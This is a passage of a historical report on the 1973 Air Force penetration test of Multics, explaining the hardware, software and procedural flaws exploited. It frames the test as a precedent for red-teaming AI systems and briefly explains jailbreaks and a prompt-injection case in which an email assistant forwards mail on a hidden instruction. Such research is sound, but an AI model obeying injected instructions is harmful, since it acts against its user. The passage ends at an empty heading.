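# The 1973 Air Force Penetration Test of Multics as a Precedent for Red-Teaming AI Systems

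## Background on Multics, tiger teams and AI red-teaming

Between March 1972 and June 1973, a small United States Air Force team broke into Multics, an operating system that Honeywell sold, with help from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor. The Air Force wanted to know whether Multics could keep military secrets of different classification levels separate on one machine. Two members of the team, Second Lieutenant Paul Karger and Major Roger Schell, published the results in June 1974 in *Multics Security Evaluation*. They concluded that nobody could certify the system as secure in its present state, although its design principles were significantly better than those of its contemporaries. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) wrote that Multics had been the most secure operating system then available in the industry.

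The exercise was a penetration test, meaning an authorised attempt to defeat a system's security controls. AI developers now test their own products in a similar way, which they call red-teaming. Whether the older practice is a good guide to the newer one depends largely on how the two kinds of system fail.

### What Multics was

Multics was a time-sharing system that let many people use one large computer at the same time, each from a separate terminal. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began designing it for a General Electric computer in the mid-1960s, with funding from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Honeywell took over General Electric's computer business in 1970 and sold Multics from then on.

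The Multics designers planned a "computer utility", a central machine that would supply computing to many customers as a power station supplies electricity. Karger and Schell point out that these customers may be rivals, so the system had to protect them from one another. Security was a primary goal from the beginning. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, the Multics developer Tom Van Vleck gives a more everyday motive as well. On every system of the mid-1960s, he writes, any user who could run a program could take over the machine, and some MIT programmers kept up an undergraduate tradition of doing so.

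The designers of Multics knew that keeping out spies was harder than controlling customers and students. In a 1965 paper, quoted in Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*, they wrote that the system did not guard against "sustained and intelligently conceived espionage" and was not meant to. The Air Force was proposing to use Multics to guard against such espionage.

### Why the Pentagon wanted one machine

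The prospective customer was the Air Force Data Services Center, which provided computing to Pentagon users working at every level of classification, from unclassified to Top Secret. Military computer centres of the time kept such users apart by running closed systems. They ran each machine at the level of the most highly classified material on it and required every user to hold a clearance for that level. To change a machine's level, operators first had to purge every device attached to it, which took a long time.

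Karger and Schell cite an estimate that the lack of anything better might be costing the Air Force $100 million a year. Anderson (1972) described one form of this waste in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*. An office could end up with a vault and encryption equipment around a terminal that handled only unclassified work, simply because the computer it connected to also held secrets.

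The alternative was multi-level security, which lets users with different clearances share one computer without seeing data above their clearance. This was difficult at the Data Services Center because its users wrote programs. Anderson noted that the centre encouraged them to program the machine directly and also wanted to admit remote programmers with no clearance. A guarded building and encrypted lines do not stop a person who already has an account from writing a program to subvert the operating system. Anderson called this person the malicious user and found that hardly any system on the market offered a defence.

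A study that the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division finished in February 1972 identified Multics as a candidate for the centre. The immediate proposal was a system for Secret and Top Secret users only, with the wider range of users left for later. Honeywell at first declined to work on improvements, saying that Multics was already secure enough, and Karger and Schell recall that the Air Force ran the penetration test to produce evidence that it was not. That motive matters less than it would in most research, because it doesn't change whether a break-in worked, but it does mean that nobody tried to measure neutrally how secure Multics was.

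### How Multics decided who could read a file

Multics kept programs and data in segments, which are named units of memory, each with its own read, write and execute permissions. For the purposes of this report, a file is a segment. Each segment had an access control list, which listed the people who could use it and what each could do.

Suppose Jones and Smith both work on a project called Inventory, and the access control list for a segment of stock records has two entries. One denies Smith all access, and the other lets anyone on the project read and write. (Both entries come from *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974), a description of the design by one of its designers.) When Smith logs in, the system attaches an identifier to everything Smith runs. When Smith's program requests the stock records, the supervisor, which is the privileged core of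 the operating system, checks the identifier against the most specific entries first and stops at the first match. It finds the entry for Smith and denies access. When Jones makes the same request, the supervisor finds the entry for the project and allows it.

The supervisor then writes Jones's rights into a few bits of a "segment descriptor word", a small record that the processor checks whenever Jones's program accesses the segment. This is efficient because the supervisor searches the list only once. However, Smith could gain access without changing the list, either by changing the bits in a descriptor or by changing the identifier to Jones's.

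One of Multics's two security barriers was a set of eight protection rings, numbered 0 to 7, with the supervisor in ring 0 and ordinary programs further out. A program in an outer ring had fewer privileges than one further in and could call ring 0 only through designated gates. The Honeywell 645, the processor that the team attacked, had no circuitry for rings, so software simulated them by keeping a set of descriptors per ring for each user and switching sets whenever a program changed rings.

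The other barrier was the distinction between slave mode and master mode. In master mode, the processor ran any instruction without checking access. Ordinary programs ran in slave mode, where the processor blocked instructions that could redirect it to a different set of descriptors. A slave-mode program could enter a master-mode routine only at the routine's first word, and the original design kept these routines in ring 0. So without a hardware fault or a stolen password, Smith could reach the stock records only by exploiting a mistake in privileged code.

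### The reference monitor

By 1972 the Defense Department had already sponsored one large study of computer security. A task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, began work in 1967 and in 1970 produced a report, at first classified, on the security that military computers needed. The Ware report gave the field much of its vocabulary. Schell then convened a second panel, and James P. Anderson, a consultant, wrote up its findings in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which criticized the Ware report's criteria for secure systems as necessary but not sufficient and said they might even have done harm.

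What the Anderson panel offered in their place was the reference monitor, an idea that Van Vleck credits to Schell. It is a mechanism that stands between every program and everything the program might use, and checks each reference against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three conditions for it:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always operate, with no route around it for any program.
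- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Karger and Schell stated the last condition more strictly in 1974, requiring that the monitor be small enough to prove correct. The panel used the term "security kernel" for the part of a system that does the monitor's job.

Most existing products failed these conditions. Anderson checked GCOS III, the standard operating system on Honeywell's large machines, against them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of monitor. But programs needed the supervisor for basic operations such as input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off, so the monitor did not always operate. If the supervisor itself was counted as the monitor, it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, too long to analyse completely. Several teams had also already broken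 into the system, so it was not protected against tampering.

Multics did better. Its rings could protect a monitor from tampering, and its segment hardware could make every reference pass through one. It was less clear whether the monitor could be small enough to check. According to Van Vleck, ring 0 held about 44,000 lines of code in 1974, and so much of it was unrelated to security that checking the security-related part was not feasible. Karger and Schell therefore started from the hypothesis that Multics was "secureable", a much weaker claim than that it was secure.

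### Tiger teams before Multics

The phrase "tiger team" came from aerospace. At a 1964 conference panel on making vehicles more reliable under tight schedules, Walter Williams, an engineer at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, proposed a team of "undomesticated and uninhibited technical specialists", chosen for experience and imagination, to track down every possible source of failure in a spacecraft subsystem. Such a team looks for accidental failures. The work changed when the phrase was applied to computers, because the team now had to imitate someone who wanted the system to fail.

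By 1972 these teams had broken into every system they had tested. Karger and Schell list successful penetrations of GCOS, of the special version of GCOS in the military's worldwide command and control system, and of IBM's OS/360. The Defense Intelligence Agency had built an on-line system called DIAOLS on top of GCOS, tested it at length in-house, and hoped to use it for several levels of classification at once. In July 1971 it invited test teams from other intelligence agencies to try the system. The tests ended in August 1972, and DIAOLS was never certified. An official history that Van Vleck quotes calls the tests a disaster for the agency, because the testers ended up in control of the system "from a distant remote terminal".

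The Anderson panel was not enthusiastic about tiger teams, even though the method had worked every time. Anderson called their value questionable because the results depended heavily on who was on the team, and because fixing the flaws a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. If a team failed to break in, the only proper conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown. Karger and Schell, who ran the most famous penetration test of the period, agreed. They wrote in their report that a tiger team could show that vulnerabilities exist but could not prove that there are none.

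They also complained that managers of penetrated systems hated to release the details, so very few accounts had reached the public. The Air Force cleared the Multics report for unlimited distribution, which is a large part of why people still discuss it but have forgotten the GCOS tests.

The testers called themselves Project ZARF. As Van Vleck remembers it, "zarf" was their private word for the plastic holder for a disposable coffee cup. They also showed Honeywell what they had done. At a meeting in a company conference room, they handed Van Vleck a slip of paper with his own password on it. He does not date the meeting.

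### AI systems and red-teaming

The AI products that developers now red-team are built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Software then picks a continuation, often with some randomness, so the same request can get different answers. The model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes from training rather than from a rule written by a programmer. Filters, often smaller models, usually screen what goes in and what comes out. The product may also include tools that let the model search the web, run code or send email. Ordinary software, of much the same sort as the Multics supervisor, connects these parts and determines, among other things, whose files the tools can open.

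AI red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model, or a product built on one, behave in ways its developer intends to prevent. The term is often used more loosely. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined it as a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", including discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found this definition strikingly vague because it didn't specify which behaviours to look for, who should look for them or what should happen to the results. They surveyed published exercises and found no consensus on any of these questions.

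The term "red team" has a separate history from "tiger team". In the 1960s the American military used a "red team" to play the Soviet Union in simulations. Some writers on computer security still distinguish red-teaming, which models a particular adversary, from penetration testing, where experts look for ways in. By that distinction, Project ZARF was mainly a penetration test, and so is much of what AI companies call red-teaming.

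Two kinds of attack come up constantly. A jailbreak is an input, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as a scene in a novel, that gets a model to do something its developer used training or filters to prevent. The attacker is the user, as in Anderson's account of the malicious user. In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against the user's wishes. For example, an assistant asked to summarise the morning's emails may forward the others to a stranger if one contains an instruction to do so.

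These attacks exploit a different kind of failure than a break-in to Multics does. A break-in to Multics exploits a logical failure, which results from a definite error in design or implementation and occurs every time its exact conditions hold. If a supervisor routine omits a permission check, Smith can read the stock records on every attempt until somebody adds the check.

A statistical failure occurs with some probability across inputs or repeated runs, and has no single faulty line of code to correct. A model may refuse a forbidden request ninety-nine times and comply on the hundredth, and more training may make such failures rarer without ruling them out.

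An AI product can have logical and probabilistic failures at the same time. If a mail assistant's software lets it open another customer's mailbox, that is a logical failure, which the Multics team would have known how to handle. Whether the model obeys an instruction hidden in a message is a matter of probability. The result may change with the wording of the instruction, the rest of the mail, or simply from one run to the next.

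## How the Multics exercise was set up and run

### The claim under test

Honeywell claimed that Multics was already secure enough. That depended on who was attacking it, and according to Karger and Schell, Honeywell did not specify an attacker. Multics designers Vyssotsky, Corbató and Graham had been more careful in *Structure of the Multics Supervisor* (1965). They promised "virtual certainty" that nobody would violate another user's privacy by accident, provided that people used the protection features intelligently. They promised "excellent protection" against someone who deliberately went after private files but was ill-advised rather than malicious, and made no promise about a determined spy.

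The designers' later claims were not much bolder. *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* (1967), a conference paper from the same MIT project, ends by describing keeping information private in systems "still not fully comprehended" as "a large and intricate problem". Saltzer ended his 1974 description of the design with several weaknesses he already knew about. So a successful break-in by a pretend spy would refute Honeywell's claim without contradicting anything the designers had written.

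The Air Force's Electronic Systems Division ran the exercise from Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts, as part of a wider evaluation of Multics for the Data Services Center. Karger and Schell's report is the second of four volumes. The others cover overall recommendations, password and file encryption, and Multics's performance under a heavy workload.

The analysis had four aims: to look for vulnerabilities, to judge whether a reference monitor was practical on Multics, to suggest interim improvements that would make the system usable among people who were all trustworthy to some degree, and to estimate how much work it would take to certify the system. Breaking in serves the first aim directly, but it can only inform the judgement about the design that the other three require.

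### The plan

The team started with the hypothesis that the fundamental design of Multics was sound but that its builders had implemented it ad hoc. If so, there would be weaknesses in all three kinds of control: the hardware, the software, and the procedures people followed, such as passwords, audit records and the routine for installing new system code.

Staffing was thin. The plan allowed less than half a man-month of work per month, a man-month being one person's full-time work for a month. Over the sixteen months from March 1972 to June 1973, that comes to less than eight man-months. With so little labour available, the team set a goal of one weakness of each kind. For each one, the plan was to:

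1. Postulate a weakness in some general area.
2. Verify that the system really has it.
3. Experiment with it on the Multics machine at the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force research site in Rome, New York, until the attack works.
4. Use the debugged attack on MIT's machine.

One of the software attacks went through all four steps. The Multics developers had dropped a restriction that supervisor code relied on, and had begun to audit ring 0 for code that still assumed it, but they never finished. The team knew about the change and, without evidence of a fault, guessed that the audit had missed something because ring 0 was so large. They found an example in June 1972, developed the attack at Rome in September, and took it to MIT in October.

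The team did not take other attacks as far. It only confirmed that one was possible. Another, which the team identified in February 1973, no longer worked at MIT because programmers there had independently fixed the fault that month. The team instead demonstrated it on the Rome machine, which still ran older software.

The attackers tried to follow the rules a real agent would. In each attack they had to extract or change sensitive system data without the maintenance or administrative staff noticing. They worked as remote users and did not attack physical security, although the machine room was known to be insecure and the communication lines unencrypted. This made their job harder than a spy's, and Karger and Schell remarked that they had fewer tools ("no phone taps") than any industrious foreign agent.

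### Rehearsal at Rome, attack at MIT

The MIT machine was a risky place to practise attacks. Van Vleck recalls that he and his colleagues used it for their everyday time-sharing and also to build new versions of Multics and first expose them to users. Anyone who controlled it could read people's files and tamper with future releases. A botched attack would interrupt real work, and a crash would leave a copy of the machine's memory in which the staff might find traces of the attacker.

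Mistakes mattered much less at Rome, where the Air Force owned the machine, the second 645 Multics system sold. In 2002 Karger and Schell argued that any professional would rehearse an attack on a duplicate in this way. Intrusion-detection software on the real target then has only "a single isolated anomaly" to detect, and has to react before the attacker erases the evidence.

The rehearsals went well, and the Rome machine never crashed. However, the two sites had no good telecommunications link, so in October 1972 someone retyped the attack code by hand at MIT and made a mistake. This caused the program to write a zero over the descriptor for the segment that held the descriptors, which crashed the MIT machine. The team corrected the error immediately. Later that day, a second mistake marked part of the supervisor as readable and writable but not executable, and the machine went into an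 endless loop trying to run it.

Karger and Schell count these two as the crashes that typing errors caused at MIT. They also describe another crash, which happened when they used an out-of-date listing of the system code and jumped to the wrong instruction. They do not name the machine, but it must have been MIT's if the one at Rome never crashed. The maintenance staff, unaware of the attack, blamed this crash on a disk read error.

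That misdiagnosis is some evidence that a real spy could have gone unnoticed even after a serious blunder. But it is only one incident, and Karger and Schell do not say how the staff explained the two crashes in October.

### Access and skill

After the results became public, a story circulated that the team had succeeded only because it had privileged access to Multics. The story had some basis, since Schell had worked on the MIT development team as a doctoral student and Karger as an undergraduate.

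In their 2002 reply, Karger and Schell wrote that they had left the development team months before anyone considered the exercise, and that they had used no privileged accounts for the attacks at MIT. The Air Force bought computer time there and on Honeywell's Multics system in Phoenix, Arizona, and both sites sold time routinely. Any user at MIT could read the Multics source code. The team did have privileged accounts at Rome and at the Data Services Center. Karger and Schell wrote that they used these only to show that an attacker could debug on a duplicate machine and to check whether hidden code they had planted in Multics had reached the Pentagon.

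If this account is accurate, it refutes the charge about access but not the suspicion that the two men knew Multics unusually well. In 1974 they had estimated that a new computer science graduate of any major university could have carried out the attacks, given a fair grasp of the published Multics design and nine months of programming on the system. The graduate would also need the source listings, which were in the public domain, and a working Multics system to practise on.

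Schell was well above that level. Van Vleck remembers him as one of the brightest and hardest-working graduate students on the project, where he wrote his thesis on dynamic reconfiguration of the system. The estimate could still be right, because it describes the skill the attacks required rather than the skill of the attackers, but the exercise had no second, less expert team to test it.

The testers' skill hardly mattered for the Air Force's purposes, because the Data Services Center had to worry about foreign intelligence services, which could recruit or train a Multics programmer. It matters more to anyone who wants to infer from the exercise how often an attacker of ordinary ability would have succeeded.

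### Rules against harm

The team's ground rule was to cause no real harm to the systems it attacked. The contracts for computer time at MIT and Phoenix specified that the Air Force would use the time for security testing and evaluation. This made the attacks legal, even though the maintenance staff who dealt with the consequences did not know about the attacks.

The team used a safe approved for Top Secret material to store its documentation, the listings of its attack programs and the passwords it had decrypted, although none of this was classified. On the computers, the team put very restrictive access control lists on the attack programs and kept the programs encrypted except when running them. The encryption was sensible because the team had shown that an access control list on Multics would not stop a competent intruder.

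These precautions protected the secrets better than the live service. The crashes at MIT must have interrupted other people's work. Karger and Schell also wrote that, in keeping with the rule, they left no trap doors, which are pieces of hidden code that stay dormant until a secret trigger activates them. But the same paper describes one that nobody found until about a year after the report came out. They had disarmed it, so it could do no damage unless someone changed one instruction. For several years after the exercise, people contacted them about unexplained crashes at MIT, in case a leftover trap door was the cause.

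Karger and Schell held the report back until the flaws behind all the break-ins it described had been repaired. The team briefed Honeywell in the spring of 1973. On 14 September it demonstrated a flaw in Multics on the newer Honeywell 6180 processor by making an unauthorised message appear on the operator's console at the Phoenix plant. Honeywell did not find the cause until March 1974. The report appeared in June 1974.

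By then Karger and Schell saw little reason for secrecy. More than half of the report's 156 pages are program listings, including the code for several of the attacks. They argued that concealing a penetration does nothing to deter a sophisticated attacker and can postpone a proper solution. Their own delay was a limited exception that covered only the flaws they described. They mentioned that they had identified further vulnerabilities in the 6180 version but had not yet demonstrated them.

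### What one break-in can prove

The exercise is a case study of one operating system, and mostly of one model of processor. That was enough to test Honeywell's claim that Multics was secure enough to hold military secrets with a spy among its users. If the claim were true, an ordinary user should not have been able to take over the machine. A single working attack therefore refutes it, however unrepresentative the attackers were and however they chose where to look. The attack also shows that a spy would need no more skill, access or labour than the team used, and might need less.

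The exercise did not establish how many flaws remained. Karger and Schell called their search "neither exhaustive nor systematic". They had not examined input and output, process management or the administrative interfaces, and they lacked the circuit diagrams needed for a complete search for hardware design faults. They had no doubt that the 645 version contained unidentified flaws.

Estimating the number of vulnerabilities in Multics would require a record of the team's failures, but the report gives no count of the suspected weaknesses that turned out not to exist. Three confirmed guesses out of four would suggest many more vulnerabilities than three out of three hundred, yet the published result would look the same in both cases.

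Changes in the hardware of the 6180, the machine that Honeywell was by then selling, happened to remove every flaw that the team had reported in the 645. The team then found new flaws in a cursory examination of the new version.

According to Karger and Schell, Honeywell announced in a press release, reported in a Phoenix newspaper in September 1973, that the Air Force had found some security problems in Multics, that all of them had been fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" the system's security. They called the release inaccurate, although by 2002 they could no longer find a copy of the newspaper article. Fixing every flaw the team reported would not have justified certification.

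The break-in also could not show how Multics ranked against its rivals. Karger and Schell concluded that it was significantly better than other commercial systems, but they had not attacked any of those systems with the same people and effort. Tiger teams had also broken into GCOS and OS/360, so a successful break-in did not set Multics apart. Karger and Schell based their comparison on design instead. They thought the Multics supervisor was structured well enough for a reviewer to pick out and check the parts that mattered for security, whereas the same review of OS/360 or GCOS would be "a literally endless task". They may well have been right, but they could have reached that judgement about how the systems were built without breaking into anything.

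## The hardware, software and procedural flaws the team exploited

The team planned to find one weakness in each kind of control, but found one flaw in the processor, three in the supervisor software and several in the procedures that the Multics staff relied on. The hardware and software flaws let the team rewrite descriptors, and a rewritten descriptor also let them reach the identifier that the supervisor compares with the access control list. Smith could therefore have reached the stock records by either possible route.

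### An instruction that skipped the access check

The most basic rule of Multics was that the processor checked the descriptor on every reference to a segment. A broken component could defeat this check, so the team wrote a program called the subverter to look for such failures on the MIT machine. Once a minute, it tried something the hardware should have refused, such as writing to a segment without write permission. It found no failed components in a year of intermittent running. But while experimenting with it, the team noticed a sequence of instructions that bypassed the access check even on a processor with no broken components.

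The sequence depended on the "execute" instruction, which makes the processor fetch another instruction from elsewhere in memory and carry it out. Only one layout worked, and it involved three segments:

1. The execute instruction sat at one of a few particular positions in a segment that the user could read and execute.
2. It referred to an instruction in the very first word of a second segment, which the user could read.
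3. That instruction took its target address from a pointer (a stored address) back in the first segment. The pointer led to a third segment, which the user had no right to touch but which the system currently had in use.

With this layout, the processor ignored the permission bits for the third segment and read or wrote whatever the user wanted. A slight change restored the check, which worked correctly if the second instruction took its address from a register (a small storage slot inside the processor) instead of from the pointer.

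Karger and Schell could not determine the exact cause because they had no complete circuit diagram of the 645. Honeywell told them informally that engineers had introduced the error in a field modification to MIT's machine, which was already in service, and had then made the same change to every other 645. The processor had presumably obeyed the rule before the modification, so a clean test result from that period would no longer have applied. Karger and Schell blamed carelessness by the hardware engineers and found no fault with the design.

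### A pointer that changed after the check

A program that calls a supervisor routine passes it data, called arguments, which often include a pointer to where the routine should write its result. This is dangerous because the supervisor runs in ring 0 and can write to places the caller can't. If a user passed the address of a protected segment, the supervisor might overwrite that segment on the user's behalf.

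The 645 had no ring hardware to catch this, so Multics used software called the argument validator. It first copied the argument list into ring 0 so that a program running on another processor could not alter the list in the meantime. Then it followed each pointer to its segment and checked whether the caller had permission to use that segment. If every argument passed, the supervisor routine went ahead.

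The validator's author had overlooked one type of pointer. On the 645, a pointer could carry a modifier that made the processor add one to a stored address each time it followed the pointer. This is handy for stepping through a list, but it means that following the pointer changes where it leads next. Suppose that Smith wants to alter a segment that only ring 0 may write. With invented locations, the attack goes like this:

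1. Smith stores two pointers side by side. The one at location 100 leads to Smith's own scratch segment, and the one at location 101 leads to the protected segment.
2. Smith stores the number 100 in a counter word and calls a supervisor routine, passing it a self-advancing pointer that goes through the counter.
3. The validator follows the pointer. The counter holds 100, so the validator arrives at the scratch segment, finds that Smith may write there, and approves the call. Following the pointer has meanwhile raised the counter to 101.
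4. The supervisor routine follows the same pointer to store its answer. The counter now holds 101, so the routine writes into the protected segment with ring 0's privileges.

Copying the argument list did not stop the attack, because the counter was outside the list. If the validator followed the pointer more than once, Smith only had to add more harmless entries before the harmful one.

The mistake was to assume that a pointer that was safe when the validator checked it would still be safe when the routine used it. Programmers now call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. MIT fixed it by rejecting any argument pointer that carried a modifier. Karger and Schell called this fix "brute force" and noted that it stopped this particular trick without solving the general problem of validating arguments.

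Karger and Schell place the flaw in the validator that checked calls to all supervisor entries, but Van Vleck remembers it as a mistake in one obsolete entry, left over from a facility called XRAY that a student had built for a thesis. He writes that the entry did nothing useful but handled its arguments incorrectly, which let the team make the supervisor patch itself. The two accounts may overlap, since the validator attack needed some supervisor routine to do the writing, and the team might have used a leftover entry.

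Van Vleck also describes this hole as the way into the MIT machine, but Karger and Schell report that they could demonstrate the validator attack only at Rome. Their account deserves more weight because they carried out the attacks and published within about a year of the exercise, whereas Van Vleck's page dates from 1993. He also seems to get the order of events wrong when he credits this exploit with leading Michael Schroeder and Jerome Saltzer to propose ring hardware that checked arguments automatically. Schroeder and Saltzer had published a design for ring hardware in March 1972, eleven months before the team found the validator flaw.

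### Fault-handling code outside ring 0

When a program attempted an impossible operation, such as dividing by zero, a routine called the signaller reported the fault to the program. To restart the program afterwards, the signaller needed an instruction that worked only in master mode, the state in which the processor checks nothing. By convention, all master-mode code stayed in ring 0, so every fault required a slow switch into ring 0 and back through the software that simulated the rings. To save time, the developers moved the signaller into the user's ring and left it in master mode.

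The Multics developers did not think that letting user programs call master-mode routines was a security problem. The hardware allowed entry only at a routine's first word, where a short standard sequence of instructions checked the call. The caller put the number of the entry point it wanted in a register. If the number was valid, the sequence jumped to that entry point. Otherwise, it saved the contents of the registers for debugging and jumped to a routine that brought the system down.

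Crashing the system when the signaller received a bad number was reasonable inside ring 0, where a bad number could only mean a bug in the supervisor. In the user's ring, anyone could crash Multics by calling the signaller with a bad number. Karger and Schell did not consider that very serious, since a crash reveals no secrets and the developers could easily have changed the response.

The team was more worried about how the sequence found the crash routine. It took the address from another register, the linkage pointer, which the caller sets. That register holds the right value in any legitimate call, but an attacker could load it with any address, call the signaller with a deliberately bad number, and make the processor jump to that address while still in master mode. The jump could land in the middle of another master-mode routine, which the first-word rule should have prevented. By choosing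 an instruction there that stored a value in memory, the attacker could rewrite a descriptor.

The attacker had to choose that instruction carefully, because the instructions after it also ran and had to return control without damaging anything. The team confirmed that the method worked but did not develop it into a tool.

The danger arose because callers control the linkage pointer and the signaller runs in master mode. These facts seemed unrelated, so Karger and Schell thought the developers were unlikely to have noticed it. Someone had proposed a special audit of master-mode code in the user's ring, but nobody carried it out. The team found the flaw by starting from the broken rule. They reasoned that the safety of master-mode code outside ring 0 depended on the programmer's cleverness, so they read the signaller to look for a mistake.

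### A register that was no longer locked

The same few instructions contained another flaw, the one the team guessed at because of the unfinished audit. It concerned the stack base, a register that helps locate the user's stack, the area where running programs keep temporary data. In the early design, only master-mode code could change this register, so ring 0 programmers could count on it to lead to a writable stack. After MIT users had started working on Multics, the developers realised that this restriction made some programming languages extremely difficult to implement, and they removed it.

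The audit missed the signaller's opening sequence, which on a bad call saved the registers on the stack before jumping to the crash routine. With the lock gone, an attacker could point the stack at any place in memory and fill the other registers with chosen values. The signaller would then write those values there with master-mode privileges.

But the call to the signaller wrote more than 20 words at once. An intruder usually wants to change only one or two, and overwriting the words next to a descriptor would probably crash the machine. The team therefore used the flaw to plant code. They aimed the write at unused space in a segment belonging to the emergency shutdown routine, which ran only after a crash, and included two instructions of their own among the saved values. A second call to the signaller, with the linkage pointer set to the planted code, then ran any two instructions the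 attacker supplied, in master mode. Restarting Multics erased the planted code, and the staff restarted it at least once a day, so the team had to plant the code again before each working session.

The team used these flaws to build utilities that read and changed protected memory. Each utility changed a single descriptor to allow full access, then did the rest of its work in ordinary slave mode. This limited the time spent in master mode or illicit ring 0 code, when an unexpected interrupt could crash the system and expose the intruder. The utility then restored the old descriptor so that the altered one would not appear in the memory dump if the system later crashed.

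### Forged names, copied passwords and reset dates

When a user logged in, Multics stored the user's name and project in a ring 0 segment, where the user could not alter them. Karger and Schell describe this identification as "non-forgeable," but their 1974 report also explains how an attacker could forge it. One sample command in the report changes two words of memory to move the user from the Druid project to SysAdmin, the administrators' project. Smith could similarly change the stored user name to Jones and open the stock records and everything else Jones could open.

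The team had expected forging a user's name to cause trouble, because the supervisor printed the name on the operator's console after certain faults, such as a disk error, and a forged name there might give the intruder away. But the supervisor kept one copy of the name for printing and another for access checks, and the team changed only the second. The list of logged-in users still showed the intruder's real name, and the person the intruder was impersonating could log in and work as usual. The login records also looked normal, because the intruder had logged in under their own name and changed identity later.

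As a member of SysAdmin, the intruder could copy the password file. Karger and Schell did this for completeness, though they thought the file had little value to an intruder. Anyone who can reach it can almost certainly reach every other file, and using a stolen password means going through the login procedure, which is usually the most closely audited part of a system.

The file contained only passwords enciphered with a cipher meant to be impossible to reverse. Van Vleck, who wrote the cipher, recalls that Joseph Weizenbaum suggested storing the square of each password. Since anyone can take a square root, Van Vleck also discarded some bits of the result, which left an attacker with 32 values to try instead of one. A bug in the compiler for PL/I, the language Multics used, was a bigger obstacle because it gave wrong answers when squaring long numbers. The team had to build tables to reproduce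 the faulty arithmetic, but still needed to try only a few hundred values. Karger and Schell credit Peter Downey, who wrote the companion volume on encryption, with reversing the cipher.

The staff who installed system software also periodically checked the date on which each segment in the system libraries had last changed, to catch unauthorised modifications. Multics recorded these dates at such a low level that an intruder could hardly avoid leaving a new one. The team evaded the check with an existing routine for resetting the dates, which allowed a segment restored from a backup tape to keep its old ones. Its designers intended it for maintenance staff, whom the intruder could impersonate, but ordinary users could call it too. The intruder noted the old dates, altered the segment, waited up to several minutes for Multics to write the new dates, and then put the old ones back.

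These procedural failures were less independent of the hardware and software flaws than the three-part plan suggests. The weak cipher and the open date-setting routine were separate mistakes, but the forged identity resulted from those flaws, because only ring 0 protected the stored name. Karger and Schell made a similar point when they called passwords and audits mere "security blankets" as long as the underlying controls did not work.

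### What the break-ins cost

Karger and Schell divided each task into three stages and estimated the labour and computer charges for each. The first was identifying a flaw, generally by reading the system's code. The second was confirming it by using it once, however crudely, to get information without authorisation. The third was exploiting it, which meant writing commands that made the flaw convenient to use.

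| Task | Identify (man-hours) | Confirm (man-hours) | Exploit (man-hours) | Total (man-hours) | Computer charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute instruction skips access check | 60 | 5 | 8 | 73 | $280 |
| Argument validator | 1 | 5 | 24 | 30 | $330 |
| Jump in master mode through the signaller | 0.5 | 2 | – | 2.5 | $20 |
| Unlocked stack base | 0.5 | 8 | 80 | 88.5 | $550 |
| Forging the user identity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | $120 |
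| Trap door in a supervisor routine | 5 | 8 | 5 | 18 | $80 |
| Copying the password file | 1 | 5 | 24 | 30 | $180 |
| **Total** | **73** | **38** | **146** | **257** | **$1,560** |

The total of 257 man-hours is between six and seven weeks of one person's work. The team kept no accounts at the time, but Karger and Schell were confident that the true figures were no higher and probably somewhat lower. However, the table leaves out the work of writing the subverter, inverting the password cipher and following up any suspicions that proved unfounded.

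The team spent 60 of the 73 identification hours on the hardware flaw and two on the three software flaws combined. This is probably because they could read the supervisor's code and go straight to the places where the developers had broken their own rules. Without circuit diagrams, they couldn't do the same for the processor and had to work from its behaviour. The half-hours in the table also reflect the work of people who had helped to build Multics, and a newcomer would have needed longer to know where to look.

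More than half of the labour went into exploitation, including 80 hours on the unlocked stack base. A spy who wanted one file and did not mind clumsy tools could have skipped much of this work. Karger and Schell thought a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times the cost nominal.

### New flaws in the 6180

The 6180 implemented the rings in hardware and ignored master mode outside ring 0, so the attacks used on the 645 no longer worked. But the first time an Air Force analyst logged in to a 6180, it crashed. One of the subverter's tests caused the crash by trying to update a counter word in a segment without write permission. The processor should have reported an access violation, but it signalled "trouble", a fault normally reserved for a failure during the handling of another fault, and the software shut the system down. Karger and Schell thought Honeywell could reasonably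 expect such problems in new and complex hardware.

A cursory look at the software revealed a more serious flaw. A program in an outer ring could enter ring 0 only through a gate, and the new hardware could restrict the program to the list of entry points at the start of the gate, but nobody had set that limit. A user could therefore jump to any instruction inside a gate, which gave an intruder the same power as the jump through the signaller on the 645.

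The other software flaw came from the conversion to the new machine. One gate, reserved for system administrators, contained routines that could shut Multics down, open any segment and alter the supervisor's data. Multics gave this gate two numbers, each with its own descriptor. It created one descriptor when a user asked for the gate by name, and that descriptor denied access to most users because they were not on the gate's access control list. Multics set up the other descriptor for the supervisor's use, and it allowed access.

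On the 645, this duplication was harmless because each ring had its own set of descriptors and the permissive descriptor was valid only in ring 0. For the 6180, the developers merged the sets into one, so an ordinary user could reach the gate by using its second number instead of its name.

The team turned the idea into a working attack in less than five man-hours, and used it in September 1973 to put the unauthorised message on the operator's console in Phoenix. The text came from Honeywell's press release about certification. In 1974, *Fortune* magazine published an interview with Steven Lipner of MITRE about the episode, and Karger and Schell found the interview a little sensational. Honeywell searched for the cause for a long time even after the demonstration, which suggests that knowing an attack exists may be little help in finding the mistake behind it.

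### Sound rules with local exceptions

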